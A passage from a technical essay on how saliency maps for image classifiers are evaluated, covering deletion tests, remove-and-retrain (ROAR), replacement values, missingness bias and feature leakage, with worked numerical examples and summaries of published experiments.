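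This depends on the vectors. If $d_4$ were 1 as well, all four informative features would contain signal and noise in the same proportion, and no choice of weights could separate them. A refitted model would then need at least one uninformative feature, and its accuracy would drop to 53 percent once all 12 uninformative features were removed. So accuracy under ROAR does not always stay flat when features unrelated to the label are removed, although random vectors will rarely produce a case this extreme.

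Hooker and colleagues conclude that the test without retraining makes a completely incorrect ranking look informative. The ranking is wrong about which features are related to the label. It is also wrong about the fitted model, since it puts features with weights of 1/8 ahead of features with weights of 7/8 and 9/8. But the model does use the 12 features, and the fall in accuracy is a real effect of losing them. The synthetic experiment is therefore as much an example of used but replaceable features as of unfamiliar inputs.

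The two rankings still produce different deletion-test results in the numerical example. Removing one informative feature lowers the original model's accuracy to 60 percent or less, while removing one uninformative feature leaves it at 82.5 percent. Comparing the curves of different rankings can therefore be useful, even though a steep curve alone does not show that a ranking is good.

Hooker and colleagues note that the base estimators on photographs behave like the worst ranking on the synthetic data. In both cases, accuracy falls quickly before retraining and much more slowly after it. This doesn't establish that the cause is the same, because we can tell which features the model uses on the synthetic data but not which ones a ResNet-50 uses on photographs.

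### How the replacement value changes the score

In a linear model, replacing feature $i$ with the value $c_i$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i - c_i)$, so the effect of removing a pixel depends on the value that replaces it. In the three-by-three image of a vertical bar from earlier, pixel d has a brightness of 0.1 and a weight of −1. Setting it to a middle grey of 0.5 lowered the "vertical" score by 0.4. Setting it to black would have raised the score by 0.1.

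The same formula shows which map does best on the deletion test. For a linear model, integrated gradients with reference $x^0$ gives each feature the score $w_i(x_i - x^0_i)$. If the reference equals the replacement value, this score is exactly the drop that the test measures, so integrated gradients gets the best possible result. If they differ, another map may do better. Hooker and colleagues computed integrated gradients with a black reference but replaced pixels with the mean colour, so the map measured the effect of a different change to the image than the one the test made.

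Picard and colleagues give a proof that the best saliency maps for a linear model depend on the replacement value. If the test replaces features with zeros, the best maps order features by $w_i x_i$, as integrated gradients with a zero reference does. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the best order depends only on the weights $w_i$, which the gradient returns. Their proof puts the largest weight first in the noise case. That direction looks wrong, because such noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so the score falls fastest if the most negative weights come first. The best order depends on the replacement value in either case.

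Researchers computed deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images, using a ResNet-50. They varied what replaced the deleted pixels, using for example a fixed colour, random noise, or shuffled pixels from the same image. The ranking of the methods changed so much with the replacement that they called the deletion test unreliable for comparing methods. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) found a similar bias on handwritten digits. Replacing missing features with zeros favoured the explanations that had themselves used default values to remove features. When a separately trained model handled the missing features, explanations made with that model did better.

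The replacement value also affects how hard it is to beat random removal. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested saliency maps for a classifier of breast MRI scans. They removed patches of each scan in steps of 5 percent and computed the area under the curve of the model's confidence, where a lower number means a faster fall. They replaced the patches with "black" or "white" values outside the range found in the test scans, or with the lowest intensity in each scan. Their classifier is a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, so they could also use attention masking, which makes the network skip a patch entirely.

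| Order of removal | Black | White | Lowest intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |
| Gradient Attention Rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM's score hardly changes from column to column, but the random baseline changes a lot, so Grad-CAM's lead grows from 0.008 with black patches to 0.176 with attention masking. With black patches, any removal lowers confidence so quickly that all the maps score about the same as chance. Removing 90 percent of the pixels causes the same problem on ImageNet.

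Poolpol and colleagues tested a single model, which had an accuracy of 57 percent on 116 test scans, and they are careful not to generalise from it. The shift in the random baseline is far too large to be chance. The best method also changes with the replacement, but those changes could be chance, because the confidence intervals of Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout overlap in every column.

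Gentler replacements tend to leave more information in the image. Picard and colleagues compared 11 common replacements and found that those that removed more information also pushed the image further from the training data. Blurring, for instance, keeps an image looking natural but leaves some of the content visible. If confidence falls slowly after blurring, it may be because the network can still detect the bird. Better ways of filling in pixels are designed to reduce this trade-off.

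### Optimising the order of removal

The deletion test uses only the order of the scores in a saliency map. Wang and Wang therefore skipped the map and searched directly for the order that gets the best deletion score, a method they call TRACE.

They divided each image into 49 square patches, which can be removed in about $6 \times 10^{62}$ different orders. Finding the best order is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves it efficiently in general, so they used simulated annealing. This search repeatedly swaps two patches in the order, keeping swaps that improve the score and sometimes keeping ones that don't, so that it doesn't settle on an order too early. They allowed 5,000 iterations per image.

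To check how close the search came to the best order, they used a coarser grid of 16 patches. For each number of removed patches, they looked for the set whose removal changed the prediction most. No removal order can beat the curve these sets form, and an order may fall short of it because removed patches can't be put back. The search came very close to this limit.

The main score combines two runs of the test. One removes the least important patches first, which should leave the prediction intact for a long time, and the other removes the most important first. The score is the difference in area between the two curves, so higher is better. On a ResNet-18, with zeros replacing the removed patches, the optimised order scored 31.69. The best of eight attribution methods, Grad-CAM, scored 16.24, while the gradient scored 11.52 and integrated gradients 10.28. The optimised order also scored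 highest on the other five networks and with the other two replacements, the mean colour and blurring.

Researchers disagree about how to interpret such an order. Wang and Wang consider it the principled explanation of how removing features affects the prediction, since it is an almost perfect answer to that question. Cai and colleagues take the result as a warning because, in their view, the search finds sequences that change the prediction as much as possible, while an explanation should reflect how the model behaves.

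Some of Wang and Wang's own results support the warning. When they searched only for the removal order that makes the prediction fall fastest, the patches ranked last, supposedly the least important, also made the prediction drop quickly when removed first. The optimised maps became noisier as the patches got smaller, which Wang and Wang attribute to distribution shift. A search that selects for any fall in confidence can find places where a small change disrupts the network, whether or not they contain evidence for the class.

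The evidence for the optimised order is stronger with large patches. Its score on the ResNet-18 was similar for all three replacements (31.69 with zeros, 32.51 with the mean colour and 33.84 with blurring), so its success does not seem to depend on one particular replacement. Wang and Wang recommend removing large patches for this reason. When they removed single pixels instead, as Hooker and colleagues did, the scores for the gradient and integrated gradients changed completely with the choice of replacement.

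## Does a steep drop tell us about the model or about the saliency map?

A deletion curve depends on the saliency map that ranks the pixels and on the model that classifies the damaged images. According to *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025), faithfulness is a property of an explanation and a model together. A curve may be steep because the map ranked important pixels first, or because the model classifies poorly when any pixels are missing.

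Random removal helps to separate the two. Let $D(f,e)$ be the accuracy that model $f$ loses when map $e$ selects the pixels. Then

$$D(f,e) = D(f,\text{random}) + \big[D(f,e) - D(f,\text{random})\big]$$

The first term on the right doesn't involve the map, so only the difference in brackets can reflect the map's quality. Suppose model A loses 60 points when a map selects the pixels to remove and 55 when the pixels are chosen at random, while model B loses 30 and 5. Model A has the steeper curve, but the map beats random removal by only 5 points on A and by 25 on B. Someone who saw only the map's two curves would probably conclude, wrongly, that the map is better on A.

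### Changing the map or changing the model

Researchers can keep the model fixed and compare several maps, one of them random. Every curve then comes from the same network with the same replacement value, so the differences come from the order in which pixels are removed. Researchers can also keep the saliency method fixed and compare models. This is harder to interpret because each model gets its own maps, so both the removal order and the network's sensitivity to removal change.

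Even perfect maps get different scores on different models. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two linear models of four features, where every feature equals 1. The first model has the weights 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. Both output 1.0, and in both the weights are the true importances. The table shows the average drop in output over the four removals (the random row is the expected value).

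| Order of removal | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| True importance | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Random | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Reverse of true importance | 0.50 | 0.35 |

The second model gets a better score only because it relies mostly on one feature. If a faulty map for that model puts the first feature, which the model doesn't use, in second place, the score is still 0.80, which beats the perfect map on the first model. Subtracting the random baseline doesn't fix this, since the perfect map beats the baseline by 0.125 on the first model and by 0.275 on the second.

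Edin and colleagues propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order could reach on that model and input. Both perfect maps then get 1, and the faulty one gets 0.82. Among language models that classify text, they found that the upper limit averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another on the same data set. They also list eleven published studies that compare unscaled scores across models. But the upper limit comes from a search for the most damaging order, and that search may exploit the network's reaction to unfamiliar inputs, as it seems to have done in Wang and Wang's experiments.

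A model's confidence also affects the curve. If we double all the weights in the three-by-three example of a vertical bar, every predicted class stays the same, and so does the ranking of the pixels. Removing the top three pixels now lowers the class score by 3.6 instead of 1.8, but the probability of "vertical" drops less than before, from nearly 1.00 to 0.83 instead of from 0.98 to 0.69. The same map therefore looks twice as good when measured by class score and worse when measured by probability, although the classifier is practically the same.

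### How much accuracy networks lose without any map

In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) measured the accuracy of several ImageNet classifiers after removing the patches whose removal lowered accuracy the most. They found these patches by testing deletions directly, so no saliency method influenced the result.

| Network | Whole images (%) | Most damaging patches deleted (%) | Loss (points) |
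|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.76 | 30.84 | 38.92 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.12 | 41.94 | 34.18 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.32 | 46.91 | 31.41 |
| VGG-16 | 71.59 | 36.39 | 35.20 |
| ViT-B/16 (a vision transformer) | 81.43 | 57.92 | 23.51 |
| B-cos ResNet-50 | 75.88 | 34.13 | 41.75 |

The loss ranges from about 24 to 42 points. Some of this variation may come from how widely the evidence each network uses is spread over the image, and some from how the network handles blank patches. After further training on images with blank patches, the ResNet-50 lost 22.95 points and the vision transformer 18.19. The gap between them shrank from 10.7 points to 4.8, which suggests that unfamiliarity with blank patches caused more than half of it.

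Hesse and colleagues therefore compare models using a rank correlation. They delete one patch at a time, record how much the class score falls, and check whether the map ranks the patches in the same order. Doubling a model's weights would not change this correlation. By this measure, networks designed to be explainable, such as the B-cos ResNet-50, had more accurate maps than standard ones. The B-cos network also had the largest loss in the table, but we could not have judged its maps from that loss alone.

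### ResNets and vision transformers

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman et al., 2022) compared a ResNet-50 with ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size (26 and 22 million parameters). The transformer converts each patch of an image into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position, so the experimenter can remove a patch by dropping its token. For the ResNet, Jain and colleagues painted the patches black.

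They removed 16-by-16-pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet test images, either in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. They ranked the patches by salience using a standard ResNet-50's saliency map. They removed the same patches in the same order for both networks, so the difference between the networks' curves can't come from the ranking.

The ResNet soon changed its predictions in all three removal orders, even when the least salient patches went first. With a quarter of the image missing, most of its new predictions had little to do with the original ones. With half of each image blacked out at random, its predictions were concentrated in a few unrelated classes, such as "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The transformer kept its original predictions even with large parts of the image missing, and when it changed them, the new class was usually related to the old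 one. Jain and colleagues call the ResNet's behaviour missingness bias, the name Sridhar and colleagues later used for their measure.

The two networks differ in architecture and in how patches are removed. An additional experiment separates these factors by painting the patches black for the transformer too. The transformer still had much less missingness bias than the ResNet, so the architecture matters even when the removal method is the same. Dropping tokens instead reduced the bias further. The bias also appeared in other convolutional networks and with other replacement colours, although it was weaker when the patches were blurred or very large.

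Jain and colleagues then kept each network fixed and compared maps. They used LIME, a saliency method that removes random sets of patches a thousand times and fits a linear model to the resulting class scores. Each patch's weight in the linear model is its importance. They tested four maps on each network:

- the network's own map
- a map from a network of the same design trained with a different random seed
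- a map from the other architecture
- a random map

On the ResNet, removing the top patches changed predictions at roughly the same rate for all four maps, including the random one. A researcher who tested only the ResNet's own map would have seen a steep curve and might have called the map good. On the transformer, removing the top patches from its own map changed predictions fastest, followed by those from the other seed's map, while the ResNet's map and the random map had little effect. The curve for the transformer's own map is evidence about the map because we can compare it with a flat one.

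We can't tell whether the test failed to recognise good maps for the ResNet or the maps were bad. LIME also blacks out patches, so missingness bias can spoil the map as well as the test. When Jain and colleagues computed LIME maps with eight replacement colours, the ResNet's top patches agreed across colours little more than random patches would. After they trained a new ResNet on images with missing patches, its own map did beat the other three. But this training changed both the classifier and its LIME maps, so we can't credit the improvement to the test alone.

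### When is retraining needed?

In the same paper's appendix on ROAR, Jain and colleagues examine whether vision transformers need retraining at all. They trained a new ResNet-50 and a new ViT-S with half of the patches missing at random. As patches were removed, the new ResNet kept its predictions much longer than the original, while the new transformer behaved almost like the old one. They conclude that retraining is important for convolutional networks but unnecessary for transformers that drop tokens. Skipping retraining has the advantage that the test can use the original model.

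That conclusion is narrower than it sounds. Their appendix describes ROAR as training on images with random pixels blacked out, but Hooker and colleagues removed the pixels each map ranked highest and trained new networks for every map. Random masking during training shows whether a network is used to missing patches. It doesn't show whether other patches contain the same information as the ones a map selects, and this redundancy also affects the ROAR score.

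Dropping tokens also works only for whole patches. If we remove a scattered 10 percent of the pixels, the chance that a patch of 256 pixels stays intact is $0.9^{256}$, or about two in a trillion. Dropping every affected token would leave no image, so this method can't replace retraining in the pixel-by-pixel test that Hooker and colleagues used.

### The same predictions with different gradients

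So far the model's reaction to removal has been the problem. The gradient map itself can also change when the predictions don't. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function $g(x)$ to every class score, so that $\tilde S_c = S_c + g$. Two lines give the result:

$$\tilde P_c = \frac{e^{S_c+g}}{\sum_k e^{S_k+g}} = \frac{e^g\,e^{S_c}}{e^g\sum_k e^{S_k}} = P_c$$

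$$\nabla_x \tilde S_c = \nabla_x S_c + \nabla_x g$$

Adding the same function $g(x)$ to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged for every image $x$, but it changes the gradient of each score by $\nabla_x g$, which can be anything. Two classifiers that always give the same probabilities can therefore have completely different gradient maps if we take the gradient before the softmax, as Simonyan and colleagues did.

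In the three-by-three example, the corner pixel a has no effect on either class. Let $g = -10a$. The gradient of the "vertical" score at a is now −10, so a ranks first by magnitude, ahead of b, whose magnitude is 2. Changing a from 0.1 to the replacement grey of 0.5 lowers both the "vertical" and "horizontal" scores by 4, so the probability of "vertical" is still 0.98. A deletion test that tracks the class score would rate this map highly, although the pixel it ranks first has no influence on the prediction.

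Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring probabilities or accuracy in deletion tests. Hooker and colleagues measured accuracy. A shift of this kind could change their saliency maps, but it would not change a given network's accuracy on a given set of altered images.

The gradient of the log-probability avoids the problem because $g$ cancels:

$$\nabla_x \log P_c = \nabla_x S_c - \sum_k P_k \nabla_x S_k$$

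The loss gradient has other weaknesses. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that a small, rapid ripple in the loss can change its gradient a lot. For example, adding $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but its slope by up to 10. The gradient is also close to zero for very confident predictions, so noise can easily hide it.

The argument proves only that gradients of class scores *can* be uninformative. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) deliberately altered a VGG19 network to show this, leaving its probabilities unchanged. Grad-CAM maps computed from the class scores then highlighted the upper left corner of the image, while maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Ordinary training does not favor such a misleading $g$, but it does not prevent one either.

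### Testing one model with another model's gradients

Srinivas and Fleuret suspected that gradient maps look sensible when the class scores also describe what images of each class look like. To test this, they trained four versions of an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred classes. The first was a standard network. They trained the second with score-matching and the third with a penalty on large gradients, both of which should make the scores describe the images better. For the fourth, they did the opposite of score-matching.

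The test removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked *least* relevant and then measured accuracy, so higher was better. The networks trained with score-matching and the gradient penalty did best on their own maps, and the fourth network did worst. The top two may have had better maps, or they may just have tolerated pixel removal better.

A second experiment removes this ambiguity. It used the gradients of all four networks to select pixels, but tested every selection on the standard network. The maps from the networks with score-matching and the gradient penalty again did best, even better than the standard network's own gradients, so robustness to damage can't be the whole explanation.

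This result is odd for a test of faithfulness, because the best-scoring maps came from networks other than the one being tested. Perhaps those maps separated objects from backgrounds better, which would help with almost any classifier. A good score on a fixed model therefore shows that the map found pixels that affect the model's output, but not that the map contains anything specific to that model. On the transformer in the LIME experiment, however, the network's own map scored best of the four.

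### Gradients of standard and robust models

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, kept the saliency method fixed, ranking pixels by the magnitude of the gradient, and varied how they trained the model. Their measure, DiffROAR, compares the top of a ranking with the bottom. They train one new network on images that keep only the top $k$ percent of the pixels and another on images that keep only the bottom $k$ percent, then subtract the accuracies:

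$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = A_{\text{top}}(k) - A_{\text{bottom}}(k)$$

The first term is the accuracy in keep-and-retrain. A positive difference means the top pixels are more useful for classification than the bottom ones, and a random ranking gets zero on average. If the top pixels alone give 70 percent accuracy and the bottom ones 75, DiffROAR is −5 points, so the ranking is worse than a random one. Both networks see the same share of pixels, so a data set that is easy to classify from a few pixels doesn't raise the score by itself.

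For networks with standard training, the results depended on the data. A simple network with two hidden layers got positive scores on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), but on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) its gradients did no better than random for most values of $k$. A ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-18 on a ten-class version of ImageNet got negative scores when the images kept less than about 40 percent of their pixels, which means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for classification than those with the largest.

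Gradients did much better on adversarially robust models. To produce such a model, researchers repeatedly make small changes to the training images that increase its error as much as possible, and train it to classify the changed images correctly. With 20 percent of the pixels kept, DiffROAR was about −5, 2 and 1 points for standard versions of DenseNet121, InceptionV3 and VGG11, three other network designs, but about 15 for robust versions. Allowing larger changes during training raised the scores further, but robust models were less accurate on ordinary images.

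Shah et al. also computed the difference without retraining. Standard ResNets again failed and robust ones passed, but for the simple networks, both standard and robust models passed. Shah and colleagues suspect that different amounts of distribution shift caused the inconsistency.

The gradient formula was the same throughout, so its poor scores on standard ResNets are not inherent to the gradient as an estimator. The scores also don't show that anyone computed it incorrectly. The next experiment suggests how an exact gradient can still produce a misleading map.

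### Feature leakage

In photographs, we don't know which pixels a model needs, so Shah and colleagues built a data set called BlockMNIST. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains the same kind of square pattern whatever the class.

The trained networks reached 99.99 percent accuracy, and blanking out the null block changed almost none of their predictions. Yet the gradients of standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of robust networks highlighted only the digit.

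In a second version of the data, the digit was always on top, and the gradients of standard networks also highlighted only the digit. So the gradients seem to highlight the null block in the first version because a digit appears in that position in *other* images. Shah and colleagues call this feature leakage.

A model with two inputs shows the mechanism. In each example, one input is +1 or −1 and gives the label, while the other is 0. The model $f = x_1 + x_2$ classifies every example correctly. For the example (1, 0), its gradient is (1, 1), so the second input looks as important as the first. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, because changing the second input would change the output. But setting the second input to zero changes nothing, since it is already zero.

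Shah and colleagues prove a similar result for a wide network with one hidden layer. They divide each input into blocks, half of which can contain the signal, and put the signal in one of those at random. They show that there is a classifier that separates the classes by the widest margin and whose gradient has the same magnitude on every block that *could* contain the signal and zero on the rest. With ten blocks, the gradient would narrow the search to five but not show which of the five matters in a particular image. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every training run finds this classifier, but in their experiment with ten inputs, standard networks did show this pattern, while robust ones picked out the right input.

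Other saliency methods leaked too. Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad all highlighted the null block on standard BlockMNIST networks, but not on robust ones. In the two-input example, integrated gradients with a zero reference would give the correct answer, (1, 0), because it multiplies the gradient by the input. But the null block in BlockMNIST isn't empty, so multiplying by the input doesn't remove the leak there.

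Objects in photographs also appear in different places, so leakage could help explain why gradient maps did badly on the ResNet-50 that Hooker and colleagues used, though Shah and colleagues did not show that it does.

### More recent comparisons of models

Even the last layer's training can change a saliency map. In *How to Probe* (2025), Gairola, Böhle and colleagues trained new final layers on identical networks with one of two losses. Binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question, produced maps much more specific to the class than the usual cross-entropy did. The softmax argument may explain why. Adding $g(x)$ to every score changes binary cross-entropy but not the usual cross-entropy, so training with binary cross-entropy limits which $g$ the network can have.

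The best-scoring saliency method can change with the network's architecture. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks, including convolutional networks and several types of transformer, and found that rankings from convolutional networks do not reliably carry over to transformers. On a common test that compares maps with a box drawn around the object, methods of the Grad-CAM family scored highest on convolutional networks and most transformers but poorly on transformers with a simplified form of attention. Even the high scores don't mean that these methods located the objects accurately, because a stricter comparison with the object's exact outline showed that the box test was largely too easy to separate good maps from mediocre ones. One of the two faithfulness measures also barely distinguished between the methods,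 so it gives little basis for ranking them.

In some tests the choice of model matters more than the choice of saliency method. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) examines networks that plan delivery routes, where the features are stops instead of pixels. Removing the stop that the gradient ranked highest changed the network's next decision in 47 to 52 percent of steps, depending on the network. Switching between the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT changed the average rate by at most two percentage points, even though the methods highlighted different kinds of features.

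A map can also score well on a fixed network through features that the network did not use for the original image. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised maps for the insertion test, which reverses deletion by starting from an empty image and adding the highest-ranked pixels first. For each image, they then found the internal channels that supported the original prediction and switched them off. The optimised maps kept about 79 to 82 percent of their insertion score, so most of the score did not depend on those channels. Ordinary saliency methods may be less prone to this because they do not search for maps that maximise the score.

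### Which part of the score can we credit to the estimator?

We can credit a map only with the drop in accuracy beyond what random removal causes on the same model, with the same replacement value and the same fraction of pixels removed. On Hooker and colleagues' ResNet-50, that extra drop is at most half a percentage point at 90 percent removal. When fewer pixels are removed, the map may account for a larger share of the drop, but we need the random-removal curve for the unchanged model to know how large.

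Crediting the estimator requires more evidence, because a lead on one network may depend on how that network was built and trained. The lead should recur on networks with other architectures and training methods, and the test should measure accuracy or probability instead of the class score. The gradient does not meet this standard, because it picks out useful pixels on robust networks but often fails to on standard ones. Bad scores call for the same caution. Hooker and colleagues used only ResNet-50s with standard training, so their results show that gradient maps of those networks do worse than random removal after retraining, but not how the same estimator would do on a robust model or a vision transformer.

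## Does retraining still test the model that was explained?

Remove-and-retrain (ROAR) uses the original network only to compute the saliency maps. If two classifiers have the same maps for every image, they get the same ROAR score, even if they work differently. Suppose one classifier recognises a bird by its beak and another by the feeder it sits on, and a faulty saliency method highlights the beak for both. The map is right only for the first classifier, but the altered images are identical, so the retrained accuracy is the same for both.

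A deletion test can distinguish the two classifiers because it runs each one on the images without beaks. The main objection to ROAR is that it measures how much information about the label remains in the data, while a saliency map is supposed to show what one particular model used.

### The reviewers and the corner pixels

The NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Hooker and colleagues raised this objection. One praised the idea of letting a new model search for redundant information, but said saliency maps were meant to answer a different question: "how is the model that I have making its decisions?" The reviewer argued that ROAR doesn't test whether a map is faithful to the original model, because it trains many new ones. Another reviewer also asked for a clearer statement of what ROAR measures, ideally with experimental evidence.

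The first reviewer also gave a test case, Decoy MNIST, from *Right for the Right Reasons* by Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017). It adds small squares to the corners of images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. *DecoyMNIST*, by Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2024), describes these squares as confounding the training data. In the training images the squares reveal the label, so a network can learn to use them and ignore the handwriting. A faithful map of such a network highlights the corners. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would wrongly rate this map below one that also highlights the digit.

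A simplified calculation shows that it would. Assume that the original network uses only the squares, and that a network that has to use the handwriting gets 98 percent right. A real test removes the same number of pixels for every map, but the table doesn't account for this.

| Pixels the map highlights | Original network, squares reliable in the test images (%) | Retrained network, squares reliable (%) | Retrained network, squares random in the test images (%) |
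|---|---|---|---|
| Corners (what the network uses) | 10 | 98 | 98 |
| Digit | 100 | 100 | 10 |
| Corners and digit | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The original network relies only on the squares, so without them it predicts the same digit for every image and is right about one time in ten. The deletion test therefore gives the faithful map an excellent score. The retrained network uses the handwriting instead, so under ROAR the faithful map seems to mark almost nothing important, and the map that adds the irrelevant digit pixels seems perfect.

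Hooker and colleagues point out in their reply, which NeurIPS published, that the corners predict the label only in the training set and are random in the test set. The last column shows this case. The original network gets only 10 percent of the intact test images right because it still relies on the squares. Removing the squares and retraining raises accuracy to 98 percent. An attentive researcher would notice the rise and conclude that the map had found something harmful. But ROAR counts low accuracy as success, so the faithful map ranks last, behind a map of the handwriting, which the network never used.

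The reply to the general objection says the manuscript already discussed using new models to evaluate an explanation of a different model, and promises to move that discussion forward.

### What a drop in accuracy can mean

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks they test are not the one they explain, although the architecture is the same. They defend the method by going through the possible outcomes. If accuracy drops after retraining, the removed pixels contained information that the new network could not replace. If accuracy doesn't drop, either the pixels were useless to the model or they were useful but the rest of the image holds the same information, and we can't tell which from accuracy alone.

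The second reason is a large concession for data as redundant as photographs, because it means that a poor ROAR score alone can't show that a map is unfaithful.

I think the first outcome needs a similar warning. A drop in accuracy shows that information about the label is gone, but the original model may not have used it. In the last column of the Decoy MNIST table, removing the digit leaves the retrained network at 10 percent accuracy, although the original network ignored the digit.

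Redundancy also affects the reverse test, keep-and-retrain. When Hooker and colleagues kept only the top-scored pixels, the accuracies of all their estimators fell within a very narrow range, and they concluded that ROAR separates estimators better. This would be expected if many different sets of pixels are each enough to classify a photograph. The top-scored pixels from nearly any map would then include one of those sets, but removing them would rarely remove every copy of the information.

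To see how much retraining changes a network, one reviewer suggested training two identical networks from different random seeds and comparing their saliency maps. Two networks trained on intact images do seem to rely on some of the same patches. In the LIME experiment by Jain and colleagues, one vision transformer's map also worked on another trained from a different seed. In ROAR, however, the second network trains on images with those patches removed, so it has to learn something else.

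### A worked example with three features

The following example is an illustration with invented data. Let $z$ and $n$ be independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. The task is to predict $z$, while $n$ is noise. A model sees three features:

$$x_1 = z + n, \qquad x_2 = n, \qquad x_3 = z - n$$

The model to be explained is $f = x_1 - x_2$. It predicts $z$ perfectly by using $x_2$ to subtract the noise from $x_1$, and it ignores $x_3$. A correct map must therefore rank $x_1$ and $x_2$ above $x_3$.

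To remove a feature, we set it to its mean, zero, in every example. The removed positions are always the same, so they carry no information about $z$. We then retrain by fitting the best possible new model to the remaining features. The table shows the average squared error, and a higher error is a better score for the map that selected the features to remove.

| Removed | Output of the original model | Error without retraining | Best new model | Error with retraining |
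|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $-x_2$ | 2 | $x_2 + x_3$ | 0 |
| $x_2$ | $x_1$ | 1 | $(x_1 + x_3)/2$ | 0 |
| $x_3$ | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 | $x_1 - x_2$ | 0 |
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | $x_3/2$ | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ and $x_3$ | $-x_2$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ and $x_3$ | $x_1$ | 1 | $x_1/2$ | 0.5 |

When $x_2$ is missing, the original model outputs $z + n$ and is off by $n$, whose average square is 1. A retrained model can average $x_1$ and $x_3$, which cancels the noise and brings the error back to zero. When $x_1$ is missing, the original model outputs $-n$ and is off by $z + n$, which has variance 2. A retrained model adds $x_2$ and $x_3$ and again makes no error.

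After retraining, the error is zero whether we remove the original model's most important feature or the one it ignores, so every feature looks dispensable. The deletion test instead ranks the features correctly, with errors of 2, 1 and 0.

With two features removed, both tests fail. Removing $x_1$ and $x_2$, the pair that the model uses, gives an error of 1 without retraining and 0.5 with it. Removing $x_1$ and $x_3$ gives 2 and 1, so both tests give a higher score to a map that puts the ignored feature in the top two. The correct pair also scores lower than a random pair would on average, since the mean error over all three pairs is 1.33 without retraining and 0.67 with it.

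The two tests go wrong for different reasons. In the deletion test, once $x_1$ is removed, $x_2$ only adds error, because the model still subtracts the noise even though $x_1$ is no longer there to subtract it from. Removing $x_2$ as well therefore lowers the error from 2 to 1. Removing one feature at a time and restoring it before removing the next, as Hesse and colleagues did with patches, would avoid this problem.

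After retraining, the result depends on which features contain $z$. Only $x_1$ and $x_3$ do, so removing both destroys all the information about $z$. The feature $x_2$ contains no information about $z$ on its own and is useful only for cancelling noise, like the 12 uninformative features in the synthetic data that Hooker and colleagues used. Keep-and-retrain does no better, since the new model makes no error with any two of the three features.

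The three-feature example shows that redundancy alone can make a correct map score worse than random removal after retraining. We can't infer from it how often this happens with photographs, which have far more features. Photographs add other possible causes, including information that the new network can use from the positions of the removed pixels.

### Models that ignore some of their inputs

The example could have used a different original model. The three features always satisfy $x_1 - 2x_2 - x_3 = 0$, so adding any multiple of this expression to a model doesn't change its predictions on real data. Here are three models that predict $z$ perfectly, with their errors after we remove one feature without retraining.

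| Model | Without $x_1$ | Without $x_2$ | Without $x_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 - x_2$ | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $(x_1 + x_3)/2$ | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| $x_2 + x_3$ | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Each model ignores a different feature, and the deletion test identifies it every time. If we retrained, all nine entries would be zero, whichever model we started from.

Hooker and colleagues also warn that ROAR behaves differently for algorithms that select features, for instance through L1 regularisation, a penalty during training that pushes many weights to exactly zero. The simplest such model is a decision stump, which predicts from a single yes-or-no question about one feature. Suppose two features are identical copies of the label and the stump uses the first. A perfect map ranks that feature highest. If we remove it and retrain, the new stump uses the second copy, accuracy stays at 100 percent, and the map appears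 to have failed.

Their remedy is to hide the inputs the original model is known to ignore and then retrain, so that the new model can't use them either. With the second copy hidden, a stump retrained without the first performs no better than chance. The remedy also works in the three-feature example. If we hide $x_3$ first, the new model's error is 1 without $x_1$, 0.5 without $x_2$, and 1 without both. The correct pair now gets the highest possible score.

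For a ResNet-50, however, nobody knows which pixels it ignores. Finding them is part of what a saliency map is for, and we can't use the map to prepare its own test. Hooker and colleagues seem too optimistic when they consider deep networks and linear models free of this limitation because these don't explicitly select features. If we fit a linear model to the three features by gradient descent, starting from weights of zero, we get $(x_1 + x_3)/2$, the perfect solution with the smallest weights. It ignores $x_2$, although no part of the training procedure selects features. A network trained on Decoy MNIST may likewise ignore the handwriting because the squares are easier to learn.

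### Importance for a model and importance in the data

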